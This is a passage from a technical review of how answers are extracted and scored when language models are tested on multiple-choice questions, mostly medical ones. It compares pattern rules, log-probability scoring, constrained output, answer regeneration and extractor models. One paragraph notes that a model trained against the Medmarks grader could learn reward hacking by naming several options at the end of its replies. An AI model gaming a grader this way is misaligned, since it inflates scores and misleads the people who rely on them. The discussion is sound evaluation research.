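Luo and colleagues, whose prompt asks for a single letter, take a more cautious approach. Their program looks for strong evidence, such as answer tags, phrases like "Answer: C" and a single letter in bold. It also looks for evidence based on layout, such as an option label at the start of the text, a letter in square brackets and a letter alone on a line. The program gives priority to strong evidence, but it returns an error if the two kinds disagree or if it finds more than one candidate. For example, a reply that begins "B. Iron deficiency" and ends "Answer: C" would produce an error.

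This approach misses more answers but makes fewer wrong extractions. That is a sensible trade-off when the prompt asks for one letter, because few replies should contain several candidates. It would work less well for chains of thought, which often discuss each option by its label.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of how strict the program is. In the main text, Luo and colleagues write that it treats any departure from the requested format as a failure to follow instructions. In the appendix, it accepts "The correct answer is D", even though the prompt forbids any words besides the letter. A model that usually replied in full sentences would score close to zero under the first account but would be scored normally under the second.

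### The Medmarks grader

Warner and colleagues tested 61 models on the 30 benchmarks of Medmarks, published in May 2026. After formatting problems in early trials, they built a tolerant grader for the multiple-choice questions. Smaller models and models trained for medicine were less likely to follow the formatting instructions. A strict grader would therefore have distorted the comparison between medical and general models, which was one of the comparisons the suite was designed for.

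The grader first removes leftover reasoning and evens out capitals, punctuation and spaces. It then looks for the correct answer in five ways, from the strictest to the loosest. For the anaemia question from earlier, where the key is B (iron deficiency), replies like these should pass:

| Step | What the grader looks for | Reply that should pass at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the letter alone | "b." |
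| 2 | the letter followed by the option's text | "B: Iron deficiency" |
| 3 | the answer near a phrase such as "the answer is:", "in conclusion" or "best supported" | "Her iron stores are empty. In conclusion, B. Start iron tablets." |
| 4 | the letter in the closing text, without a negation | "A and C would make the red cells large, which leaves B." |
| 5 | the option's exact text in the first or last sentence, without a negation nearby | "Iron deficiency is the most likely cause." |

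The last two steps check for negation so that "not B" or "B is incorrect" doesn't count as choosing B. But no list of negative phrases can be complete. For example, "B would surprise me" rejects B without using any obvious negative word.

In the constructed output about hepatitis B, the grader should find C at step 3 if its list of phrases includes "the best answer is". Otherwise, it would search the closing text, where the only single letter is the B in "hepatitis B", and would mark the correct answer wrong. If the key were B, it might mark the reply correct even though the reply's answer was C.

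The rules above find a letter without using the key and compare the two afterwards. The Medmarks grader, as Warner and colleagues describe it, searches for the correct answer instead, so each extra step gives wrong replies, as well as correct ones, another chance to pass. Suppose the key is B and a model writes "The answer is A. If iron tablets fail, reconsider B." Unless the grader stops when it finds a different letter at step 3, it could find the B at step 4 and mark the reply as correct.

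Warner and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The grader can mark a reply as wrong if the correct answer appears only in the middle of a paragraph. For example, it would probably reject this reply:

> Her ferritin is very low. Iron deficiency explains all of her symptoms. She should also see a gynaecologist about her periods.

The grader also marks a reply as wrong if it pairs a wrong letter with the correct text, such as "A: Iron deficiency". The researchers call this a "problem", in quotation marks, and it is debatable whether it is one. The model seems to have reached the correct diagnosis, but it would have marked the wrong box on a real answer sheet. A rule that checks only the letter would also mark the reply wrong.

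They expect to find more faults if developers use the grader for training. Medmarks can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high score. The model may learn to exploit gaps in the grader (reward hacking), for instance by mentioning several options at the end of each reply. A gap that rarely matters in an ordinary test could then affect a large share of the outputs.

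### Yes, no and maybe

The basic pattern for PubMedQA is `\b(yes|no|maybe)\b`, where the vertical bars mean "or". Case matters less here than with option letters, so the program can safely ignore it. The word boundaries (`\b`) are essential, since "eyes" contains "yes", and "not", "normal" and "diagnosis" all contain "no".

The harder problem is that "no" is a common word in medical research. If the question is whether a new operation is as safe as the old one, and the model's reply is "There was no difference in complications, so yes", a rule that takes the first match extracts "no" when the intended answer is "yes". A rule that takes the last match gets this right but fails on "Yes, there was no difference in complications." Requiring a phrase such as "the answer is" before the word makes the search more reliable, provided that the prompt asks for that phrase. Wu and colleagues used a process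 similar to their first-letter rule for these questions. One reply they print begins "Based on the study, the answer is yes", and either a first-match or a phrase-based rule would extract the intended answer from it.

A reply may also mean "maybe" without using the word, as in "the evidence is inconclusive". A rule that searches only for the three labels would miss such replies, mostly on questions whose correct answer is "maybe". A random choice among the three labels would be right a third of the time on average, well below the score for always answering "yes".

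## How extraction errors change the score

An extraction error changes a model's score only if it causes a right answer to be marked wrong or a wrong answer to be marked right. If the key is B, the model chose C and the program records D, the model scores 0 on the question either way. The effect on the score therefore depends on which outputs the extraction rule misreads, as well as how many.

### Eight causes of failure

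The table below shows how two simple rules handle made-up replies to the anaemia question, whose correct answer is B (iron deficiency). The phrase rule looks for "answer is" followed by a letter. The letter rule takes the last standalone capital from A to D. "None" means a careful reader could not tell which option the model chose.

| Cause | Reply | Intended answer | Phrase rule | Letter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
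| Unexpected format | "I would choose option B." | B | nothing | B |
| Option text without its letter | "She has iron deficiency." | B | nothing | nothing |
| Letter and text disagree | "The answer is A, iron deficiency." | none | A | A |
| Several answers | "The answer is B or C." | none | B | C |
| Negation | "It must be B, because C is incorrect." | B | nothing | C |
| Truncated output | "Option A would make the red cells large, so" | none | nothing | A |
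| Refusal | "I cannot give medical advice. A doctor should see her." | none | nothing | A |
| Letters in medical terms | "The answer is B. Check her vitamin D too." | B | B | D |

Unexpected formats, missing letters, truncation and refusals mostly cause misses, while contradictions, multiple answers, negation and medical terms mostly cause wrong extractions. However, the looser letter rule returns an answer for seven of the eight replies, and only one of those answers is the intended one.

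When a model refuses to answer a question, the extraction rule is correct to find no answer. The question scores 0 because the model did not answer it, not because extraction failed.

In *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, researchers told Meta's Llama 2 70B to respond with a single letter, but one reply contained a diagnosis, necrotizing fasciitis, and no letter. A reply from PMC-LLaMA 13B, a medical model, was "3 OPTION IS CORRECT". In *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, one reply included "the correct answer is option C" after a statement that options A and D were incorrect. The phrase rule would miss this answer because of the word "option", and a rule that took the first standalone letter would return A. The researchers extracted answers like this by hand.

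Some researchers try to prevent extraction errors instead. In *Harnessing advanced large language models in otolaryngology board examinations*, researchers told the models not to explain their answers, because the models tended to justify rejecting the other options, which could have complicated extraction. This works, but it rules out chain-of-thought prompting. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, when a model's first reply was ambiguous, the researchers sent the question again and asked for a single answer. This removes most extraction errors, but it gives models that reply ambiguously a second try that other models don't get.

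Truncated outputs show how much the type of extraction rule matters. Jo and colleagues limited their reasoning models to 4,096 tokens, and between 2.8% and 6.8% of outputs ended before the reasoning was complete. They applied each model's best-performing rule to these unfinished outputs. For two models, that rule searched for capital letters and returned an answer for more than 90% of the unfinished outputs. For the other three, it searched for phrases such as "correct answer is" and returned nothing for 31% to 55%. Most of the answers that the capital-letter rules returned were wrong, and these wrong answers accounted for 54% of one model's unfinished outputs and 66% of the other's.

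### How well patterns agree with human readers

To measure extraction errors, someone has to read the outputs. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) did this for eight models that are small by current standards, with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models answered questions from a corrected version of MMLU and could write up to 512 tokens.

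The researchers wrote 18 patterns after looking at samples of the outputs. Their program tried the patterns in order and kept the first match. Four doctoral students then read 1,000 outputs, 250 from each of four prompts, and recorded the option the model had chosen or marked the output as having no valid answer. They could not see the answer key or which model had produced each output.

Molfese and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

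κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of outputs on which two readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The kappa values below are multiplied by 100.

| Prompt | Patterns and humans | Humans with each other | Outputs with no valid answer (of 250) |
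|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer format | 97.9 | 98.7 | 5 |
| Worked examples | 97.3 | 100.0 | 8 |
| Free text | 90.7 | 98.2 | 16 |
| Chain of thought | 84.3 | 97.0 | 29 |

If the four letters are about equally common, chance agreement is around 25%. A kappa of 84.3 then means the patterns extracted the same answer as the humans from about 88% of the outputs, compared with about 98% for the fixed format. So the patterns misread roughly one chain of thought in eight, but only about one fixed-format reply in sixty.

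The chain-of-thought prompt asked for the same final "Answer:" and letter as the fixed-format prompt, so a missing instruction does not explain the difference. Longer replies gave the models more chances to go wrong. Of the 29 chains of thought with no valid answer, 11 contained conflicting answers, 10 reached the token limit, 7 did not answer with one of the options, and 1 was a refusal. Humans also found the chains slightly harder to read than the short replies, but their agreement fell by less than two points, compared with almost 14 for the patterns.

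These are general questions, and the patterns might do worse on medical ones. One of the 18 patterns matches "is", a space, a capital letter and then a space or full stop. It doesn't require "is" to be a separate word, so it also matches the end of "hepatitis B". Given the reply "Hepatitis B serology is negative. The best choice is C.", the program would return B. The same pattern would extract A from "Her blood group is A." Neither error can happen if the reply contains "Answer: C", because the program first tries the pattern that matches this wording.

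### Rules that change the ranking

Extraction errors can change the ranking of models because they lower some scores more than others. Jo and colleagues applied the five rules described in the previous section to five open reasoning models: three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (32, 14 and 8 billion parameters) and two 8-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek. On MMLU, the 8B Qwen3 model ranked ahead of the 32B and 14B versions under strict-match. Under answer-is-correct, the order was 14B, 32B, 8B. The two DeepSeek models also swapped places between these rules.

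The differences were larger on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. Jo and colleagues added a sixth rule, the one lm-evaluation-harness provides for this benchmark.

| Rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict-match | 15.3% | 13.0% | 15.7% |
| flexible-extract | 47.2% | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| instructed-format | 52.6% | 59.5% | 45.8% |
| last-extract | 66.8% | 63.4% | 62.0% |
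| answer-is-correct | 68.4% | 65.2% | 64.2% |
| built-in MMLU-Pro rule | 72.1% | 69.4% | 64.6% |

Qwen3-32B scored between 15.3% and 72.1% depending on the answer-extraction rule. Both of these scores came from the same prompt, which changed only for the instructed-format row.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rules designed for MMLU. As printed in the paper, four of them accept only the letters A to D, so they cannot extract a correct answer of E or later. This restriction does not explain the lowest score, which came from strict-match, a rule that accepts any text after its phrase. But the middle rows are hard to interpret. If the correct answers were spread evenly over ten letters, a rule restricted to A to D could score at most about 40% on ten-option questions, yet answer-is-correct reached 68.4%. Jo and colleagues may have widened some patterns for MMLU-Pro, although they describe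 the rules as unchanged.

A simple pattern can also work better for some developers' models than for others. On MMLU-Pro, Nowak and colleagues found that an "answer is" pattern matched more than 95% of most models' outputs, but only about 70% to 80% of the outputs from two DeepSeek models. If the researchers had used only this pattern, the DeepSeek models would have lost many more points than other models with the same level of knowledge.

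### Misses on medical questions

Medical studies sometimes report how often their program fails to find an answer. The rates range from almost zero to more than 80%, depending mostly on the model.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) tested three reasoning models on 8,627 medical questions, each in five versions. The program used to extract answers could not read 3.46% of the outputs from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the rate peaked at 6.40%. Another measure, truncation, affected 0.79% of that model's outputs. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and gpt-oss-120b, neither problem affected more than 0.02% of outputs. At that rate, the program would miss less than one answer on the MedQA test set.

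Extraction fails more often for smaller models without built-in reasoning. *Calibrated?* (2026) reports that a program extracted an option from only about 91% to 93% of the replies that Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B gave to medical multiple-choice questions. Causes of failure included missing brackets, several options in one reply, and explanations that never named an option. The extraction rate was 99.2% for a medical model, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, and up to 100% for larger models. So medical training does not always come with worse formatting, although Warner and colleagues saw that tendency in their early trials.

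Extraction fails most often on questions about medical images. In *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning, the program found an answer in 15.97% of HuatuoGPT-Vision's replies, 18.60% of Med-VLM R1's and 47.52% of MedMoE's. Scores based on so few readable replies are a very poor measure of how well these models understand images.

Most replies that extraction rules reject may still contain an answer. *MedVision* (2025) asked models to locate structures in medical images and to measure lesions, angles and distances. Its rules rejected between 7.8% and 21.0% of replies, depending on the task. When a language model reread the rejected replies, the share without a readable answer fell to between 1.4% and 6.1%. These tasks require numbers in a fixed layout, so the rates would probably be lower for option letters.

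Formatting can also distort a comparison between two settings. Warner and colleagues tested models on about 1,100 medical calculations, with and without a calculator and a tool for running code. They examined 219 questions on which GLM-4.7 did worse with the tools. In 46.6% of these, about 102 questions, its final message had no readable answer. If all of those messages contained the right number, unreadable replies alone would have lowered GLM-4.7's score with tools by about nine percentage points.

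None of these studies reports how often its rule returned the wrong answer, and miss rates alone cannot show that.

### A formula for measured accuracy

Three numbers determine how far extraction errors move a score:

- a is the share of all questions on which the model's intended answer is right. Outputs with no intended answer count as not right.
- e is the share of those right answers that the program fails to credit, because of a miss or a wrong extraction.
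- f is the share of all other outputs that the program credits by mistake.

Out of N questions, the model answers aN correctly, and the program credits aN(1 − e) of them. It also credits (1 − a)Nf of the remaining outputs. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the measured accuracy M:

M = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)f

The error in the score is therefore

M − a = (1 − a)f − ae.

The two kinds of error change the score in opposite directions and can cancel out. Suppose e and f are both 2%. For a model that is right half the time, the program removes one point and adds one, so the score is correct even though the program misjudges one output in fifty. Extraction errors almost always lower the scores of models at the top of a league table, because these models give few wrong answers that could be mistakenly credited. At 96% accuracy, the program removes the 1.9 points worked out earlier and adds back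 only 0.08.

### How a gain can look like a loss

Suppose that chain-of-thought prompting raises a model's true accuracy from 80% to 84%, but also makes its replies harder to read.

| | Answer-only | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Intended answers that are right (a) | 80% | 84% |
| Right answers not credited (e) | 1% | 8% |
| Other outputs credited by mistake (f) | 0% | 2% |
| Right answers credited, a(1 − e) | 79.2% | 77.3% |
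| Mistaken credit, (1 − a)f | 0% | 0.3% |
| Measured accuracy (M) | 79.2% | 77.6% |

The model improved by 4 points, but its measured score fell by 1.6 points. With f at 2%, any e above about 6.1% in the chain-of-thought setting would turn the improvement into a measured loss.

Even a rule that isn't obviously bad could produce these error rates. They would arise if the program missed 2% of the chains and misread another 6%, picking one of the three other letters at random. Right answers would lose the point in both cases, so e is 8%. A misread wrong answer would match the key a third of the time, so f is 2%.

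Molfese and colleagues found reversals like this in real data. They scored every model's outputs with their 18 patterns and again with xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. The table shows the three models whose scores under the patterns fell when the prompt changed from the fixed format to chain of thought.

| Model | Change by patterns | Change by xFinder |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% to 38.8% | 44.3% to 44.9% |
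| Llama-2-7B | 43.1% to 37.7% | 43.3% to 43.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.4% to 53.0% | 58.1% to 58.0% |

Llama-3.2-1B lost 5.4 points when scored with the patterns but gained 0.6 when scored with xFinder. If the xFinder score is close to the true score and f is near zero, the patterns failed to credit about 14% of this model's correct answers in the chain-of-thought setting, but almost none in the fixed format.

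The small gains are less certain than the disappearance of the losses, because xFinder also makes mistakes on long replies and often assigns an option to outputs that humans consider invalid, which could add a few undeserved points. The other five models gained from chain-of-thought prompting under both methods, so pattern matching does not always reverse the result. The risk of a reversal seems greatest when a model gains little from reasoning and often ignores the requested format. Some medical studies that report a loss from chain-of-thought prompting may have this problem too.

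### What the miss rate can rule out

The miss rate limits how much damage misses could have done. Suppose a share m of outputs are misses and all of them score 0. If someone read those outputs and credited every right answer, the accuracy would rise by at least 0 and at most m:

M ≤ accuracy after reading the misses ≤ M + m

In the study by Linzmayer and Elhadad, correcting extraction errors could raise the DeepSeek model's score by at most 3.46 percentage points, averaged over all versions of the questions. For GPT-5.4, the limit is a negligible 0.02 points.

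The true increase is probably well below the limit. Some missed answers are wrong. Truncated chains may also be wrong more often than others, since Warner and colleagues found that models tend to write more on questions they get wrong.

For a comparison between two settings, the limits work in opposite directions. If D is the measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting, and m₀ and m₁ are the miss rates in the answer-only and chain-of-thought settings, reading all the misses would give a gain between

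D − m₀ and D + m₁.

In the worked example, D is −1.6 points. If the 1% of answer-only replies that were lost were all misses, and the chain-of-thought miss rate was 2%, the gain after reading the misses would be between −2.6 and +0.4 points. The true gain of 4 points is outside this range because wrong extractions caused most of the error, and the range does not account for them.

Pattern matching can lower a score substantially even when its miss rate is low. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested 36 models on general questions and told them to end with "Final answer:" and their choice. On multiple-choice questions, pattern matching lowered the score of Qwen3-32B by 23.8 points. Misses accounted for only 0.5 of those points. The other 23.3 came from outputs in which the program found text after the phrase, but it did not match the key exactly. A reply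 such as "Final answer: B. Iron deficiency" could fail in this way if the key is just "B".

Because of these errors, Qwen3-32B fell about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models. Gemma-3 4B, a much smaller Google model, rose about six places, although its score barely changed. The researchers used another language model's verdicts as the reference. Those verdicts matched human readers' in 97.5% of 3,212 checks, so their error rate is too low to account for a 23-point gap.

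The limit also applies only if every miss scores 0, as it does in the study by Sadanandan and Behzadan. It doesn't hold if the program replaces misses with random guesses or leaves them out of the calculation. Suppose a paper reports 80% accuracy after excluding 10% of outputs. The program counted 72% of all outputs as correct, so reading the excluded ones could give an accuracy anywhere from 72% to 82%, and the reported figure is near the top of that range.

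### Checking a sample by hand

To estimate e and f, researchers have to compare the program's results with a human reading of the same outputs. A useful check takes four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of outputs for each model and setting.
2. Have a reader record the intended answer, or "none", without seeing the answer key or what the program extracted.
3. Compare the reader's answer with the key to see whether the model was right.
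4. Compare that result with the score the program gave.

Suppose someone checks 250 chain-of-thought outputs and gets these counts:

| | Program gave 1 | Program gave 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended answer right | 193 | 17 | 210 |
| Intended answer wrong or missing | 1 | 39 | 40 |

The estimate of e is 17/210, or about 8.1%, and the estimate of f is 1/40, or 2.5%. Whoever reads the replies should not see the answer key, because an ambiguous reply looks more like the correct answer to someone who knows it.

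With these estimates, researchers can correct the score on the full test. Solving the formula for a gives

a = (M − f) / (1 − e − f).

In the worked example, M is 77.6%, e is 8% and f is 2%, so a is 75.6/90, or 84%. This equals the true accuracy because the example uses the true error rates, which a sample can only estimate roughly. With 17 errors in 210 right answers, a 95% confidence interval for e runs from about 5% to 13%. The interval for f is wider, about 0.4% to 13%, because it is based on only 40 outputs. The uncertainty in f matters less for an accurate model, since f applies only to the small share of questions the model did not get right.

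The sample size should depend on how large a score difference researchers want to interpret. If a reader checks 300 outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. That check would be enough to support a 10-point gain, but not to separate two models whose scores differ by half a point.

Each prompt setting needs its own sample of replies to check for extraction errors. If Molfese and colleagues had checked just the answer-only replies, they would have found that their patterns were nearly perfect, but learned nothing about how well those patterns worked on chain-of-thought replies. Pooling the settings would also hide a high error rate on chain-of-thought replies, because the answer-only replies would lower the average.

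Researchers with little time for reading can concentrate on misses and on outputs for which two rules return different answers. This finds errors faster than random sampling and is a good way to improve the patterns. But it overlooks outputs that both rules misread in the same way, so estimating e and f also requires a random sample of the outputs on which the rules agree.

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) includes a check of answer extraction for mathematics problems. The researchers read 500 outputs, sampled across tasks and model families, and reported that their program extracted an answer from 98.7% of them, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. Of the failures, 47% contained contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% had other faults, such as endless repetition of one character. But 1.3% of 500 outputs is only six or seven, too few for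 these percentages to be informative. The researchers left unreadable outputs out of their accuracy figures because they considered the models at fault. If so, it would have been more consistent to count those outputs as wrong, since a model that never settles on an answer has not solved the problem.

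## Ways to score without pattern matching

Researchers can avoid pattern matching by reading the choice from the model's probabilities, restricting what the model can write, asking it for the answer again, or giving the reply to a second model to read. All of these methods leave fewer questions without a recorded answer, but sometimes by producing an answer that the tested model never gave.

### Log-probability scoring

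In log-probability scoring, the model writes nothing. The program sends it the question and options, followed by "Answer:", and looks up how likely each option letter is to be the next token. It returns the most likely one:

answer = argmax P(c | question, options, "Answer:"), where c is A, B, C or D.

Programs usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, which rank the letters in the same order. For the anaemia question, a model might give B a probability of 62%, A 5%, C 7% and D 3%. The other 23% would go to tokens such as "The" or an asterisk. The program returns B. It always returns a letter, even when the model is almost certain to begin with "The".

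This method takes the least compute because the model reads the prompt only once. But testers need access to the token probabilities, which some commercial providers do not supply.

The most likely letter after "Answer:" can differ from the option the model would choose in a written reply. When Molfese and colleagues compared log-probability scoring with human readings of generated replies, the agreement (Cohen's kappa times 100) was 94.1 for prompts with a fixed answer format but only 74.7 for free text. If chance agreement is about 25%, the second figure means the two differed on roughly one question in five. Some of these differences are not errors, because a model that replies freely often reasons a little before choosing, and log-probability scoring records its choice before that reasoning.

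For the same reason, the method doesn't fit chain-of-thought prompts, and Molfese and colleagues left it out of that setting. It measures answer-only performance, but the scores aren't necessarily low. Sadanandan and Behzadan got higher accuracy for MedGemma from log-probabilities than from generated answers.

### Constrained output

Testers can also let the model write, but block every token that would break a required format. If Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens, the probability of writing token s becomes

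P(s)/Z if s is allowed, and 0 otherwise.

In the anaemia example, the four letters have a total probability Z of 0.77, so allowing only those letters raises the probability of B from 62% to about 81%. At temperature 0, the model writes the most likely allowed letter, which log-probability scoring would also return for the same prompt. A one-letter constraint therefore has the same weakness as log-probability scoring, but it can work with providers that don't reveal probabilities.

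Commercial providers usually offer this feature for JSON, a text format with named fields. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all convert a schema, which describes the required fields, into a grammar that limits which token the model can generate next. A schema for an examination could have one field, "answer", with four permitted values.

Output in a valid format can still contain wrong answers. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on filling in fields from source material. Every model produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none filled in more than 80.4% of the values correctly.

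A schema with only an answer field prevents written reasoning, so it turns any prompt into an answer-only prompt. Testers can put a "reason" field before the answer field, but studies disagree about whether the format lowers accuracy.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free replies with JSON and three other formats. For six open-weight models, requesting a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. The test most like a medical examination was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. On this test, Qwen3-32B scored 52.0% with free replies and about 45% with JSON, whether or not a grammar enforced it. However, only 7 of the 48 comparisons on GPQA were statistically significant. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku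 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Across three models, the effect of asking for JSON ranged from a 5.7-point gain in accuracy to a 3.4-point loss. Enforcing the JSON grammar then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcing an output format does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. They give a proof for the case where the reasoning is already fixed. If the constraint allows the correct answer, the probability of writing it changes from P to P/Z, where Z is the total probability of the tokens the constraint allows. For an answer of several tokens, P is divided by the product of the Z values. Since Z is at most 1, the probability cannot fall.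 In their experiments with eleven models on mathematics and letter puzzles, constrained output did at least as well as unconstrained output.

The proof is limited because it counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. In the anaemia example, the 23% of replies that begin with another token get no credit, although many of them might have ended in B. The proof also cannot show that a constraint leaves the reasoning intact, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that constraints on the reasoning itself can help or hurt.

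The 25-point loss for Llama-3.1-8B is reason enough to test each model with and without the constraint. Lee and colleagues describe another failure, which occurred when a grammar forced GPT-5.4-nano to write XML, another format with labelled fields. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation, and its accuracy on mathematics fell by about 59 points. In a multiple-choice test where the field accepted only the letters A to D, the placeholder would have been a letter, and nobody could have told it from a real answer. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) raises a similar concern that small models may produce a wrong answer in a valid format.

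The safest design lets the model reason freely and constrains only the final answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does this in one call, using a special token to switch the constraint on. This adds 5 to 20 tokens. When the constraint started too early, it cut the reasoning short, and accuracy on school mathematics dropped by more than 30%.

Lee and colleagues called the model twice, first to answer freely and then to put the answer into the required format. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and in some cases accuracy exceeded that of the free replies. Qwen3-8B scored about 7 points higher on GPQA after reformatting than with its free replies. Reformatting alone should not make answers more accurate, but the second call included the question again, so the model may have answered questions that its first reply had left open, or restated answers that the extraction rule had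 missed.

### Answer regeneration

Jo and colleagues deliberately use a second call. Their method, answer regeneration, sends the original prompt, the whole output and the word "Answer:" back to the same model with its built-in reasoning switched off. For multiple-choice questions, the program then picks the most likely option letter. This is log-probability scoring with the model's earlier reasoning included in the prompt. The procedure closely resembles the two-call scheme of Kojima and colleagues, and Jo and colleagues do not claim technical novelty.

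They compared it on MMLU with whichever of their five extraction rules gave each model its highest score:

| Model | Best rule | Regeneration | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 87.1% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8% | 85.0% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 83.3% | 1.2 |
| R1-Llama-8B (DeepSeek) | 64.8% | 68.8% | 4.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B (DeepSeek) | 77.6% | 80.7% | 3.1 |

Scores from regeneration also ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size. The researchers then read 300 outputs on which the two methods disagreed, and their own reading matched the regenerated answer far more often than the rule's answer.

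The choice of scoring method changes how much reasoning seems to help. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 78.4% by log-probability. With reasoning, its score was 3.7 points higher under the best rule and 8.7 points higher under regeneration.

Some of the improvement may come from new answers rather than better reading of the original ones. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that a regenerated answer can differ from the one the model stated. Like any two-call scheme, the method also returns a letter when the reasoning stopped at the token limit. For Qwen3-32B, 2.8% of outputs were unfinished, and the best rule already marked 37.1% of those correct. Even if regeneration got all the others right, that would explain only 1.8 points of the 5.0-point gain. For each of the other four models, the same calculation gives a maximum larger than the whole gain, so unfinished outputs could account for all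 of it, although regeneration is unlikely to have got every one right.

Testers can reasonably count a letter that follows unfinished reasoning, since it comes from the model they are testing, but the model had not given that answer in its output.

Using a different model for the second call is harder to justify. R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% when it regenerated its own answers, 72.1% when Qwen3-32B regenerated them, and 68.9% when a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters did. Reading the answers therefore does not seem to require a large model, and the roughly three extra points with Qwen3-32B probably came from that model's own knowledge. Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for both calls.

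The cost is one extra call per question. The model writes very little in it but has to read all of its earlier reasoning.

### A second model as extractor

An extractor is a language model that finds the answer in a reply, replacing pattern matching. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a family of small models to do this. xFinder receives the question, the reply, the type of answer and the permitted options, and returns one of the options or the label "[No valid answer]". It is not given the answer key, and an ordinary program can compare its output with the key afterwards.

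The training set contained 26,900 replies. GPT-4 labelled each one twice, and people relabelled the replies on which the two labels differed, along with all the mathematics. Yu and colleagues then tested xFinder on replies to 11 tasks that were not in the training data. For questions with lettered options, the results were:

| Method | Correct extractions | Correct scores |
|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness patterns | 65.9% | 81.2% |
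| OpenCompass patterns | 77.5% | 87.4% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.5% | 97.5% |

The scores are more accurate than the extractions because a misread wrong answer often still correctly scores 0. GPT-4 got only 65.8% right on the same extraction task, so a general model is not necessarily a good extractor. The smaller version of xFinder processed 200 of these replies in about 10 seconds on one graphics processor, while GPT-4 cost $1.34 for the same number.

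The independent check by Molfese and colleagues also favoured xFinder. The table adds log-probability scoring and xFinder to the pattern figures from the previous section (kappa times 100):

| Prompt | Log-probability | Patterns | xFinder 0.5B | xFinder 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer format | 94.1 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Worked examples | 90.4 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| Free text | 74.7 | 90.7 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
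| Chain of thought | not applicable | 84.3 | 90.3 | 89.7 |

xFinder had little advantage over patterns when the prompt fixed the format. Its advantage was largest for chains of thought, but it still fell well short of the agreement between two human readers, which was 97.0.

Most of the remaining disagreements were over replies in which humans found no valid answer but xFinder returned an option. In one, the model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe (option A) but then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". To test this weakness, Molfese and colleagues built a set of 1,000 replies whose final answer contradicted the reasoning, and another 1,000 whose reasoning supported several answers. The 8B version of xFinder flagged 1.9% of the contradictory replies and 10.9% of those with several answers. The smaller version flagged 0.6% and 0.9%.

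The result for contradictory replies is debatable, because testers could count the stated letter, as they would on an answer sheet. xFinder would then be right to return B and wrong only if it returned A. Its failure to flag replies with several answers is harder to defend, because any letter it returns depends partly on xFinder and not only on the reply.

An extractor can also answer the question itself. Molfese and colleagues wrote three kinds of ambiguous reply, none of which settled on an option, so xFinder should always have returned "[No valid answer]". For one kind, the 8B version returned a letter for 58.9% of the replies to MMLU questions, and 68.2% of those letters matched the answer key. Guessing would have matched about 25%, so xFinder must have used its own knowledge. The smaller version returned a letter for up to 96.9% of the replies, but only 23.1% of those letters matched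 the key.

This behaviour inflates the tested model's score. If a share m of its outputs has no valid answer, the extractor returns a letter for a share r of them, and a share s of those letters is right, the accuracy rises by

m × r × s.

In the human readings that Molfese and colleagues collected, 11.6% of the chains of thought had no valid answer, compared with 2% of the fixed-format replies. With the 8B version's rates of 58.9% and 68.2%, scores would be inflated by 4.7 points for chains of thought and 0.8 for the fixed format. Chain-of-thought prompting would therefore appear to raise accuracy by almost four points even if it had no effect. The true inflation is probably smaller, because the researchers designed their ambiguous replies to cause extraction errors.

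### Judges and answer matching

A judge is a language model that decides whether a reply is right, rather than identifying which option it contains. If the judge is given the reference answer, it only needs to compare the reply with it; otherwise, it has to work out the answer itself.

Testers who have a reference answer can leave the options out of the question. The tested model answers in its own words, and a second model checks whether the reply means the same as the correct option. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this method answer matching.

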